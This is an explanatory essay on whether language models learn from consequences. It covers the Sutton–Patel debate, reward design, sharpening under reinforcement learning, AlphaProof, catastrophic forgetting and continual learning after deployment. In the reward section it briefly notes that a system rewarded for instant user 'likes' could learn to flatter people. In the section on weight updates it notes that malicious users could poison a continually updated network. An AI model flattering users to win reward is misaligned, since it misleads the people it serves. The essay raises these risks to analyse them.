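If the claim is true, it can't be because the model couldn't run experiments, since Einstein ran none for his 1905 paper on relativity. He worked from published physics, and a library of 1900 held much of what he needed, including Maxwell's equations for light, Michelson and Morley's failure to detect the earth's motion through the ether, and Lorentz's suggestion that moving objects contract. But no author in that library was willing to give up the idea that events simultaneous for one observer are simultaneous for everyone. A network that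 accurately predicted what physicists of 1900 would write would therefore give that step a low probability. Whether further training in solving problems could still lead the network to take it is an empirical question.

Researchers have begun to build the kind of network this test needs. A group in Zurich and Cologne trained a family of models called Ranke-4B from scratch on historical writing, mainly to let historians explore what people of the time thought. The training text for the earliest version stops at 1913. The models have four billion weights and learned from about 80 billion tokens of text, which makes them tiny by current standards, so a failure to revolutionise physics would tell us little. A success would also be hard to trust, because a single modern introduction to an old book could give the answer away, as could a questioner who knew which assumption to ask about. For now,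 the claim about 1900 is a guess about how an experiment would turn out.

The same kind of network could also test long-range forecasting. Astral Codex Ten notes that nobody wants to wait fifty years to score a fifty-year forecast, and that the ideal solution would be an AI with no knowledge of modern events. It could forecast decades that are already over, so people could check its forecasts right away.

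### A forecast made on request

Sutton can still reply, as he did to Patel, that an answer is not a substantive prediction if the system won't be surprised when the answer turns out to be wrong.

The tournaments don't refute this reply. When Cassi AI's system gives an event a 70% chance, ForecastBench later compares that forecast with what happens, but the system doesn't need to receive the result. Some forecasting programs do revise their probabilities as they work. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* describes one that writes down a probability and a summary of the evidence, then updates both after each search. But it makes these updates before it gives its final forecast, and they don't change the network's weights.

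ForecastBench can also only test expectations that somebody has turned into a question. A woman walking down the street expects the pavement to hold her weight, and will notice at once if it doesn't, even though nobody has ever asked her to forecast it. She has far more expectations like this than she could list.

None of this makes the original sentence true, because it was about the ability to predict. A meteorologist who retires and never looks at another weather chart has stopped learning, but her last forecast was still a forecast, and it was still right or wrong about the rain. By that standard, systems built on language models can predict what will happen over a few months, with access to the news, about as well as the best professional forecasters. Sutton can still fairly say that being wrong doesn't change these systems unless a developer arranges for it to.

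## Does reinforcement learning after pretraining give a language model goals and a standard of success?

In one phase of training, developers reward a network for answers that work, so that it changes when it is wrong. Whether this gives the network a goal matters a great deal to Sutton, who told Patel that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence". Without goals, he says, you have "just a behaving system". He takes his view of intelligence from John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name in the 1950s and defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. "Computational" excludes other things that help people achieve goals, such as physical strength and money.

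McCarthy's definition doesn't restrict whose goals count. Sutton calls winning a chess program's goal, even though its programmers chose it. He adds the condition that a goal must concern some change in the world. Taken literally, this would exclude a program that looks for mathematical proofs, yet he allows that such a program has a goal. His examples better fit a weaker condition, that the system's outputs must change the situation it faces next. A chess move changes the position, and a step in a proof changes what remains to be proved. On this reading Sutton is right about pretraining, because a guess about the next token doesn't change the document, but his objection no longer applies once a network's outputs have consequences and a reward depends on them.

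### The objective and the system

Another reply is that you can't tell what a trained system is like from its training objective. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), a post on Astral Codex Ten, compares next-token training with evolution. Evolution selected people for having children, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about having children, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy. The post adds that, according to an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensation, but nobody concludes from this that people only predict sensations.

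Its best evidence comes from a study by Anthropic researchers of how the company's model Claude predicts line breaks in text. The network represents its position in the line as a point on a helix in a six-dimensional space, and it compares that position with the line's length by rotating the helix. The training objective required good predictions but didn't specify this method.

This is a good argument against inferring that a network has no goals from the fact that it learned by predicting tokens. It doesn't show that a pretrained network has goals, and the comparison with evolution is weakest here. Hunger and fear helped animals survive by changing what they did. Pretraining never favours a network for the effects of its output, because the output has no effects during pretraining. Goals could help the network only indirectly, by helping it predict people, who have goals. For example, a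 detective's next question is easier to predict if you keep track of what she is trying to find out.

In 1890 the psychologist William James suggested that we can recognise a goal by watching how something responds to an obstacle. Iron filings drawn to a magnet just press against a card placed in the way, whereas Romeo will climb a wall to get to Juliet. Vafa and colleagues' detours were a similar test for their taxi networks, and the one trained on random routes almost always arrived, although it had only learned to predict recorded turns. So prediction can produce behaviour that keeps heading for a destination. But whether that network arrived never affected its weights, and reinforcement learning adds that effect.

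### Opinions and outcomes

Developers now use at least six kinds of reward. They differ in how closely they fit what Silver and Sutton call grounded reward, which measures the effects of an action rather than what somebody thought of it beforehand.

| Reward | What decides it | Prejudgement or grounded? |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | A rater compares several answers | Prejudgement |
| Learned judge | A network rates the answer, often after learning from human raters | Prejudgement, made by a machine |
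| Known answer | A program compares the final answer with a stored one | In between |
| Unit tests | A computer runs the program that the network wrote | Grounded in what the program does on the chosen tests |
| Formal proof | A proof checker examines every step | Grounded, once someone has stated the theorem |
| Task outcome | Someone or something looks at the result, such as whether an order went through | Grounded |

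Rewarding a model for matching known answers is hard to classify, and Silver and Sutton treat it both as learning from human data and as learning from experience. They list training a network to match "the correct answer, as determined by human experts" among the methods of the era of human data. They also praise the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model learned to reason largely through such rewards, as an early success of learning from experience. Both classifications have some merit. This training resembles learning from human data because a person worked out the answer in advance and nothing happens in any environment. But the reward doesn't depend on the method, so a network that finds a better method than its teachers know still gets the reward, which a human rater might not give.

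Ignoring the method also means ignoring mistakes in it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, print a network's solution to a competition problem about what the 900 residents of a town own. The network correctly concludes that 73 of them own all four items, but it makes two arithmetic mistakes. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel when it subtracts one total from the other. An automatic check of the final answer would give this solution full marks, while a proof checker would have rejected it. The researchers themselves present it as an example of correct reasoning.

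A grounded reward can still be a bad one. Silver and Sutton's list of grounded signals includes profit, exam results and "likes". If a user clicks "like" on a diet plan after following it for three months, that is some evidence that the plan works. If the user clicks right after reading it, the click still measures a real effect of the plan, but only that it pleased the user. A system rewarded for such clicks could learn to flatter people.

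### AlphaProof's human proofs and its own

Silver and Sutton's main example of learning from grounded reward is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that had seen about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated about a hundred million of its own. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training in more detail, and human writing plays a larger part in it than one would expect from those numbers.

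The network first learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. To provide enough practice problems, a language model translated about a million problems from English into some 80 million formal ones, often producing several versions of the same problem.

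During training, AlphaProof searched for a proof or disproof of each problem. It received a reward of −1 for every step, so shorter proofs scored higher. Some of the translations were wrong, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still practice by disproving false statements. The network did not train on its failed attempts. In each batch, 90% of the steps came from its own successful proofs and disproofs, and 10% came from human ones.

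One part of the network proposes proof steps. It learned from these successes with the same cross-entropy loss used in pretraining, but Lean's checks determined which proofs it learned from. Another part learned to predict how many steps remained, which makes it a value function in Sutton's sense, and each finished proof showed how accurate those predictions had been.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, a general-purpose language model suggested hundreds of answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. Sutton says that generative AI can supply variation but not evaluation. Here the language model supplied the variation, and AlphaProof evaluated it.

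When Patel raised Olympiad mathematics, Sutton agreed that these systems "can have a goal to find the proof", and that people in some way give them that goal. But he thought mathematics was a special case, because finding a proof means working out the consequences of assumptions you already have, which he compared to planning. In the empirical world, you have to learn what the consequences are.

Mathematics does differ from the physical world. Hubert and colleagues compare proving a theorem to a single-player game in a perfect simulation, where AlphaProof can try a step, see exactly what the step does and go back. Nobody can do this with a customer or a potato field. This makes a transition model of the world harder to learn than one of Lean, but it gives no reason to think that a system can have goals only in mathematics. If a reward for finding proofs gives AlphaProof a goal, then a reward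 for fixing a fault in a program gives a coding agent one too. Software also falls somewhere between Sutton's two cases. A program's behavior follows from the rules of the machine, but in practice programmers often have to run the program to find out what it does.

### Starting from human text

Patel's main reply to Sutton is that imitation gives a network a useful start on learning from real feedback. This argument doesn't depend on whether pretraining gives the network goals or a true model of the world. In his follow-up, Patel borrows Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels. Coal and oil will run out, but no civilisation could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels. Patel also points out that AlphaGo, which learned from human games, was superhuman, although AlphaZero later did better without them. He concludes that human data isn't necessarily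 harmful, but stops helping much at a large enough scale.

The arithmetic of reinforcement learning shows why a network needs some kind of start. In a common algorithm called GRPO, the network attempts each problem several times, and the training program compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

An attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage becomes less likely. Suppose the network makes eight attempts and one succeeds. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the network learns nothing. A network that produced tokens at random would practically never produce a success to learn from.

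Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested how much text a network needs to be trained on before reinforcement learning can improve it. They pretrained a network with a billion weights on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and trained each copy on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. For a copy saved after 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised the score on primary-school problems from about 2% to about 18%, although some runs with copies this early didn't improve at all. For copies saved after 10 billion tokens or more, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as the usual method, which trains the network on worked solutions before reinforcement learning.

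Reinforcement learning helped less on competition problems. Making the network four times as large raised its scores but not its gain from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the pretraining corpus increased that gain considerably. This supports Patel and suggests that the subject of the text matters. Every version of the experiment used human text, so it doesn't show whether a completely different way of starting would work.

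Yue and colleagues explain how pretraining on human text could also hold a network back. Most attempts that stray far from what the network learned there are nonsense and fail, so reinforcement learning pushes it back towards what it already does. Sutton had speculated that researchers become psychologically attached to human knowledge, but this mechanism could keep a network close to its starting point even without such attachment.

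### One bit per episode

Patel doesn't think today's reinforcement learning is efficient. He estimates that a network rewarded only for the final outcome learns on the order of one bit per episode, even if the episode is tens of thousands of tokens long.

One bit is the most that a pass-or-fail reward can convey. If the chance of success is p, the average information in the result is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

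This equals 1 bit when p is one half. It falls to 0.08 bits when the network succeeds once in a hundred attempts, because failure is then almost certain. Ten million episodes can therefore provide at most ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, which is about the size of *Moby-Dick* as a text file.

In pretraining, every token provides a correction. If the average surprise is two bits per token, a 20,000-token document provides 40,000 bits, while a reinforcement learning episode of the same length with a pass-or-fail reward provides at most one. This comparison overstates pretraining's advantage, because much of the surprise is about details like the colour of a character's coat, and some is noise that no network could learn to predict, whereas the reward is about whether the attempt worked. Still, the difference is so large that it's hard to see how a network could learn English or Python from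 pass-or-fail rewards alone.

AlphaProof gets more than one bit of information from a proof. Lean returns the result of each step, its search finds which steps lead nowhere, and the value function learns from the number of steps remaining. A coding agent also gets a lot of information from error messages and printed results. But if the training only rewards the final outcome, the network doesn't learn to predict them.

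Sutton and Patel largely agree that agents learn from more than rewards. Sutton said in the interview that an agent learns "from all the data", and that reward is a small but crucial part of what its transition model has to predict. Patel thinks animals learn mainly by modelling what they observe. Fine-tuning the network on every token it observes would be the obvious way to imitate this, but researchers have told him that the simplest version doesn't work well. The fact that rewards carry little information is therefore a reason to start with human text only if the alternative is learning from rewards alone, and Sutton doesn't propose that.

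### Does practice add ability?

Even if reinforcement learning gives a network a standard of success, it might only make the network better at choosing among things it could already do. Researchers study this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. They usually let the network make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

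C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For example, if 2 of 10 attempts succeed, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three contain no success, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

A network can get better at the first attempt while solving fewer problems overall. Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
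|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Researchers call this *sharpening*. Yue and colleagues found a milder version of it in many networks. In one experiment, they trained a network with seven billion weights on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
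| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On a different set of 30 competition problems, a pretrained network solved 23 when it could make many attempts. After reinforcement learning it solved 19, all among the original 23. But in a comparison of six algorithms, three slightly raised pass@256 on the 821 problems.

Training a network to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, however, raised the network's score at every value of k. Copying therefore extended what the network could do when practice had not, which is some evidence against Sutton's view. But the stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had improved its own reasoning through practice.

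The 2026 replies give different explanations for sharpening. Bansal and colleagues found sharpening only when reinforcement learning followed training on worked solutions. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained network, pass@1 and pass@32 both rose. Prior training on worked solutions can't be the whole explanation, because sharpening also occurred in Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments, where the networks hadn't been through a separate phase of such training. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, while in the earlier study the pretrained network often overtook the one trained with reinforcement learning only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

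*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems instead of the average. Some problems that the pretrained network had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but others that it had solved could no longer be solved, so the total hid the gains. Training only on the problems with the lowest success rates raised pass@256 above the pretrained network's score on difficult tests. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives nearly the opposite advice. It finds that training is safest when correct answers are already common, and recommends protecting the network's original behaviour on problems that it rarely solves. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) is closer to Yue and colleagues' view. It reports that training changes which outputs the network chooses but not its internal representation of arithmetic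 errors.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as a new ability. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that these methods can't make progress if the pretrained network never produces a correct answer. But softmax never gives any token a probability of zero, so every answer is possible in principle. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would succeed eventually. If a network goes from solving a problem once in a billion attempts to solving it nine times in ten, it has gained an ability by any practical standard. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose its move 37 about once in 10,000 times, so the move was already within the range of human play, but Sutton still counts it as a discovery.

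AlphaProof is the best evidence that practice can do more than sharpen what a model can already do. After its main training, it could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems with a short search. Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions couldn't match this even with vastly more searching. AlphaProof trained for about a million steps on 80 million problems, while Yue and colleagues' experiment ran for 450 steps on 2,000 problems. The systems differ in many other ways, but the difference in training suggests that some of the sharpening results may come from too little practice on too few problems.

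Sutton's objection about goals doesn't depend on the outcome. If a network used to find the right answer once in fifty attempts and now usually gives it on the first try, it has changed because that answer worked.

### Furnished playgrounds

The remaining objection is that people arrange the whole process. Patel himself describes reinforcement learning environments as playgrounds that humans have furnished to teach particular skills. Engineers choose the tasks, write the tests and decide what earns a reward.

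The fact that somebody else chose the reward can't be a decisive objection, because a squirrel didn't choose to like nuts either. Sutton himself calls the reward function arbitrary. The training environments are a more serious limitation. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on Patel's site, argues that a task must have a checkable result and also be "grindable", meaning that a thousand copies of the agent can attempt it from the same starting point. Programming is grindable because engineers can give each copy an identical set of files. Online shopping has an equally clear result, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Developers have to build imitation shops, inboxes and chat programs instead, which takes a lot of work.

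Nobody can build a good enough copy of an election, a court case or a new business. The result may take years, and no one can rerun the campaign with one speech changed to see if that speech won it. AI companies are betting that an agent trained on enough artificial tasks will manage these as well, but the essay calls whether it will an open empirical question. As agents become better programmers, they may build more of the practice environments themselves, but people would still have to decide which ones to build and what counts as success in them.

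## Do language models learn from consequences after deployment?

Reinforcement learning changes a network's weights when its answers fail, but developers stop this training before they release the network. Suppose a baker orders flour on Monday and asks a released AI assistant when it will arrive. The assistant answers Wednesday, because most suppliers take two days. The flour arrives on Friday, and the baker types, "It came on Friday. This mill always takes four days."

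Her message is now part of the network's input. If she asks about her next order in the same conversation, the assistant will probably allow four days, even though the network's weights have not changed.

When she starts a new conversation, the input no longer contains the correction. Many products therefore keep a memory file. A program saves a note such as "flour mill takes four days" and adds it to the input when it seems relevant. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories, so he tattoos clues on his body. The note helps only if the program saves it, finds it when it's needed and replaces it when the delivery time changes. In August 2026, Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* criticized Claude's memory for routinely bringing up irrelevant notes, such as by relating a question about fruit flies to the user's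 job search.

The company may also keep the conversation in its logs, but this changes nothing until engineers use them to train the next release. They can't simply use ordinary next-token training on the whole conversation, because that would make the assistant's wrong answer more likely as well as the baker's correction. They could train only on the baker's words, or give the answer "Wednesday" a low reward. But they would hardly want to store a fact about one mill in weights that millions of people share. It would be more useful to train the next release to ask how long a supplier usually takes.

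### What "surprised" could mean

A language model can assign probabilities to the baker's words before it receives them, as it did with documents in pretraining. It can therefore have expectations that turn out wrong, contrary to one of the several claims in Sutton's charge that it will not be surprised. Its predictions may be poor, because developers usually train chat systems only on the assistant's side of conversations, so the network gets less training in predicting users than in answering them.

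After release, an unexpected outcome affects the network's behaviour only while some record of it is in the input. The network's next estimate in the conversation is four days, so its behaviour does change there. The outcome never affects the weights unless someone trains them again, so Sutton is right that it does not change the network lastingly.

Patel replied to Sutton that models can adjust in context. His example was a model that starts on a mathematics problem, writes that its approach is wrong and begins again. This is a weak example because the model is reacting to its own writing, without any feedback from the world. A coding agent that runs a program and reads the error message is a better example, because the computer, not the model, produced the message.

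Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder at Oak Lab, told Sequoia Capital that the network learned before release how to respond to new information in its input, so responding to it involves no further learning. But a training algorithm is also a fixed rule for turning new evidence into different behaviour. Context and weights differ more in how much they can hold and for how long. In the same conversation, Sutton made the stronger point that building a language model required an enormous number of new concepts, all of which formed in the weights, and he wants that process to continue.

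In their joint paper, Silver and Sutton count adaptation in context as learning from experience. By that account, the baker's assistant learns until the baker closes the chat window.

### Learning inside a conversation

Researchers call this kind of adaptation in-context learning, and OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020, according to Transformer. For each token the network processes, its layers add two lists of numbers, a *key* and a *value*, to a store. The network compares each later token with the stored keys and gives the most weight to the values whose keys match best. When it works out the date of the second flour delivery, it can use what it stored for "always takes four days".

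A network can use this for more than looking up a fact. Lampinen and colleagues' agents used the results of their own experiments to find a causal connection that was missing from their training data, without any change to their weights. But they had only a few variables to consider and a few steps to remember.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested current systems on longer and more realistic sequences. In one task, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have unhelpful names, and prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. For each question, the system may make up to 15 exploratory queries, and its reward is the share of them it doesn't use. A system that remembers how the database works should need fewer queries over time. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and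 change formats, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong. The other tasks include fixing bugs in a shared body of code, forecasting furniture sales and playing poker against an opponent with exploitable habits.

A strong model could score well on these tasks without learning anything along the way. The researchers therefore run each system twice, once with its history and once with a fresh start on every question. They report the difference as a share of the improvement that was possible:

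gain = (reward with history − reward without) ÷ (maximum reward − reward without)

If a system averages 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15 ÷ 0.60, or 25%. A separate reward score compares every system with the same baseline, GPT-5.4 without history. The table shows six of the twelve systems on the project's leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*. The leaderboard's figures differ slightly from the paper's.

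| System | What it carries forward | Reward | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The whole history | 19.6% | 24.1% | $30 |
| GPT-5.4 | The whole history | 18.9% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | The history, condensed when it gets long | 18.5% | 24.1% | $39 |
| GPT-5.4 with Mem0 | Saved notes, of which it retrieves the ten most relevant | 14.8% | 22.4% | $18 |
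| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad | Notes that it keeps revising | 13.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 with ACE | A playbook updated after each problem | 6.6% | 7.7% | $63 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than systems built to manage memory. The rewards support this conclusion. On gain, however, GPT-5.4 improved more with Mem0 than with its full history, though it started lower with Mem0.

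The best systems achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. This figure may make them look worse than they are, because nobody knows how much of the maximum a perfect learner could reach, and the project was still working on human scores for comparison. The leaderboard also lacks the strongest models released since. Systems often formed a wrong belief early and kept it even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Those that kept the whole history relied too much on the latest problems and too little on earlier ones that were still relevant. Sutton's criticism applies even within the context window, because the systems had the evidence in their input and didn't change their behaviour enough.

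Remembering a correction is only part of using it. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces a test of whether systems can combine a new fact with what they already knew, drop beliefs it makes outdated, and bring it up when nobody asks about it directly. The baker's assistant would pass such a test if it warned her, unprompted, that flour ordered on Wednesday wouldn't arrive in time for Friday's wedding cake.

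### Why developers don't update the weights

Training the network on the baker's correction as soon as she types it could fix that mistake, but it can also spoil other answers, because the same weights contribute to many of them. Researchers first saw this problem in small networks more than 35 years ago and called it *catastrophic forgetting*.

A predictor with only two weights can show the problem. The first weight is the usual delivery time for any supplier, and the second is an extra amount that applies only to the flour mill. The weights start at 2 and 0, so the predictor forecasts two days for every delivery, which is correct for everyone except the mill. The flour takes four days, so the error is 2. Each weight that contributed to the prediction then changes by its step size times the error.

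| | General weight | Mill weight | Prediction for the mill | Prediction for other suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 0 | 2 days | 2 days |
| After, with step sizes of 0.5 and 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 4 days | 3 days |
| After, with step sizes of 0.01 and 0.99 | 2.02 | 1.98 | 4 days | 2.02 days |

Both updates correct the prediction for the mill, but the first worsens the prediction for every other supplier because it assigns half of the error to a weight they all share.

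The last row shows Sutton's proposed solution, in which every weight has its own step size and the network learns those step sizes too. Most would become tiny, protecting what the network has already learned. In 1992 Sutton published a method for this called IDBD, which keeps a decaying record of each weight's recent changes. IDBD increases a weight's step size when new errors keep pushing the weight in the same direction as before, because its steps have been too small. It reduces the step size when errors push the weight back and forth, because the weight is probably following noise.

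Companies currently use less ambitious methods. They mix old training data with new to help the network retain what it learned before. They also use *low-rank adaptation*, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Transformer likens this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but won't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. A set of extra weights takes no more storage than a short phone video, so a company could in principle keep a separate set for each customer.

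Developers have other reasons to be cautious about updating a network's weights after release. If every comment changed the weights, malicious users could teach the network to be racist. A company that tests a network for safety before release would also have to keep testing it as the weights changed.

### Networks that stop learning

Even a network that avoids forgetting can have trouble learning after deployment, because long training can make it worse at learning anything new, an effect called *loss of plasticity*. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated it in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (*Nature*, 2024).

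One experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. A network learned to tell two categories apart, was tested on new photographs from both, and then moved on to another pair. Its accuracy fell from 89% early in the sequence to 77% by the 2,000th pair, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Forgetting can't explain the decline, because each test came right after training on the categories it covered.

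In a second experiment, the researchers added image categories five at a time until there were a hundred. At first, continuing to train the same network worked better than starting again with random weights. By the end, the continuously trained network was about 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on the same hundred categories.

Many units in the declining networks had stopped responding to any input, the weights had grown large, and the remaining units had become more alike. A new network starts with varied random weights, which help it learn. Ordinary training gradually reduces this variety and never restores it.

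Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, keeps supplying new random units. The network trains in the usual way, but the algorithm also keeps a running score of each unit's usefulness:

usefulness = average size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

A unit with an average output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A unit with an average output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.01 and −0.02 scores only 0.06, because the rest of the network barely uses it. Occasionally, the algorithm replaces a very small share of the lowest-scoring units. It gives each new unit random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the network's answers don't suddenly change. It also protects new units from replacement for a while, since they need time to become useful.

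Networks trained this way kept learning new pairs of categories throughout the sequence. A standard technique that keeps weights small also helped a lot, but some popular techniques, including the Adam training algorithm, could make the problem worse.

These networks were far smaller than language models and were trained through thousands of abrupt changes of task. The experiments show that networks trained with standard methods can lose the ability to learn, but not how soon a language model would lose it in ordinary use. They also don't establish Sutton's statement to Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". Replacing idle units addresses loss of plasticity, and he relies mainly on the separate step sizes to address forgetting.

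### The big world hypothesis

This would matter less if developers could teach a network everything it needed before release. Sutton and Javed's *big world hypothesis* is that they can't, because the world is always far more complex than any agent in it. Javed points out that even the two largest AI systems in the world could never fully model each other, because they would be equally complex. Every agent must therefore rely on rough approximations, and one that suits the world in general will be poor in some parts of it, as two days was for the flour mill. An agent that keeps learning can fit its approximation to the part it is in.

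Sonya Huang of Sequoia suggested that developers could generate artificial data to cover whatever human text leaves out. Javed replied that for a drone that navigates by echolocation, someone would have to understand the problem quite well to say what good artificial data looked like, whereas the drone could learn by flying. Sutton added that a program that generates data is itself a small world, and that it can't supply data on how one robot's motors will wear or what the investors he was talking to were thinking. The Tech reports that in his lecture at MIT he also argued that other people make learning during deployment essential, even if one sets the physical world aside.

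Huang's best counterexample was self-driving cars, which several companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to improve those simulators repeatedly when cars behaved differently on real roads. The engineers got feedback from the world and passed it on to the cars. That seems right, though it also shows that learning before release can achieve a lot if enough people are willing to do this work.

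The hypothesis gives good reason to think that an agent must adapt to its surroundings in use. It doesn't show that the agent has to change its weights to do so, since the baker's correction was useful as a sentence in the input. Pretraining also leaves less to learn, because a network trained on text about thousands of suppliers needs only a few words to adjust to another one.

Javed replies that some changes are so fundamental that notes can't replace practice. He describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk. Over two or three years, they learn to walk again by watching their feet. A language model might face a similar change if it had to work in a programming language built on entirely unfamiliar principles, where knowing the rules wouldn't be enough.

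### Training on live users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has come closest to learning in use on a large scale. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or ignore. In September 2025, Cursor described how it used these responses as rewards. In its example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and making no suggestion earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is

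0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the network does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. This kind of training needs responses to the current version of the network, so Cursor released new versions several times a day. It took an hour and a half to two hours to release one and collect enough data for the next update. Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that programmers accepted them 28% more often.

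Here the consequences of a deployed model's actions do change its weights, on the same day. Javed accepts Tab as an example of continual learning, along with Cursor's larger Composer model. He objects that each update pools the responses of many thousands of people. A programmer who wants to teach her own copy something specific has to compete with all the others. The reward is also limited, because accepting an edit shows only that it looked right to the programmer, and she may find that it was wrong when she runs the program.

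In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT trained a network to write its own training material. The network reads a passage and writes statements that follow from it. A program then trains a copy of the network on those statements and asks it questions without showing it the passage. The more questions the copy gets right, the higher the reward, so the network gradually learns to write more useful material. Before any of this training, a network with seven billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this to 33.5%. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, training on the network's own material raised it to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% reached with material written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

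When the researchers applied one update after another, the network got worse at questions about earlier passages, so the method did not prevent forgetting. The method also needs questions with known answers to calculate the reward, and the baker doesn't provide any with her correction.

*Test-time training* avoids forgetting by discarding the weight changes after each task. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues (2024) used it on puzzles from ARC, a test in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. Before the network answers, a program turns the examples into a small training set by hiding one pair at a time and rotating or reflecting the grids. It trains some extra weights on this set, runs the network on the puzzle and starts afresh for the next one. A network with eight billion weights solved 53% of the public validation puzzles this way, and on some versions of the test the extra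 training made accuracy up to six times higher. The method meets Sutton's demand that the weights should change but doesn't achieve what he wants, because the network carries nothing it learned over to the next puzzle, as a memory file would allow.

Google's Titans design, first published in December 2024, comes closest to answering the objection about surprise. It adds a small memory network to a larger one. While the system runs, the memory network changes its own weights whenever the input differs from what it predicted. This is close to what Sutton means by surprise, but the larger network's weights stay fixed, so its concepts remain as they were at release.

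The assistants most people used in 2026 relied on simpler methods. Pathways AI describes continual learning in products from August of that year as large collections of text files that programs insert into the context at the right moment. It mentions a model that would work in an organisation by day and update its weights at night, but only as a hope for the future.

### Will longer contexts be enough?

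Some researchers think language models won't need weight updates after deployment. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, published on Patel's site in June 2026, sets out their case before arguing against it. They accept that networks need vastly more examples than people do, but argue that developers train a network once and then use it in billions of conversations. They say users need a network to learn well within a session, and networks keep getting better at that. If a new employee takes six months to become useful, perhaps a network could keep those six months in its context.

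A rough calculation shows that this is conceivable. Someone who reads and writes 20,000 words a day gets through about 27,000 tokens, or 3.3 million in 125 working days. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about two million tokens in its context window. But a job involves more than text, and video fills a context window much faster. A network also has to make good use of a long context, and Asawa and colleagues' systems had trouble with far shorter histories. The essay quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that quality may drop when developers train a network on shorter contexts than it later handles.

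The essay predicts that learning on the job will be the next major advance. It estimates that AI companies use 30% to 50% of their computation to run their models, which currently does almost nothing to improve them. Yet a company could discover what mistakes its model makes in real organisations while the model is in use there. The essay also argues that a context can't keep growing with every user and every month. People compress what they learn instead of keeping a complete transcript of their lives, and the compression helps them apply it elsewhere.

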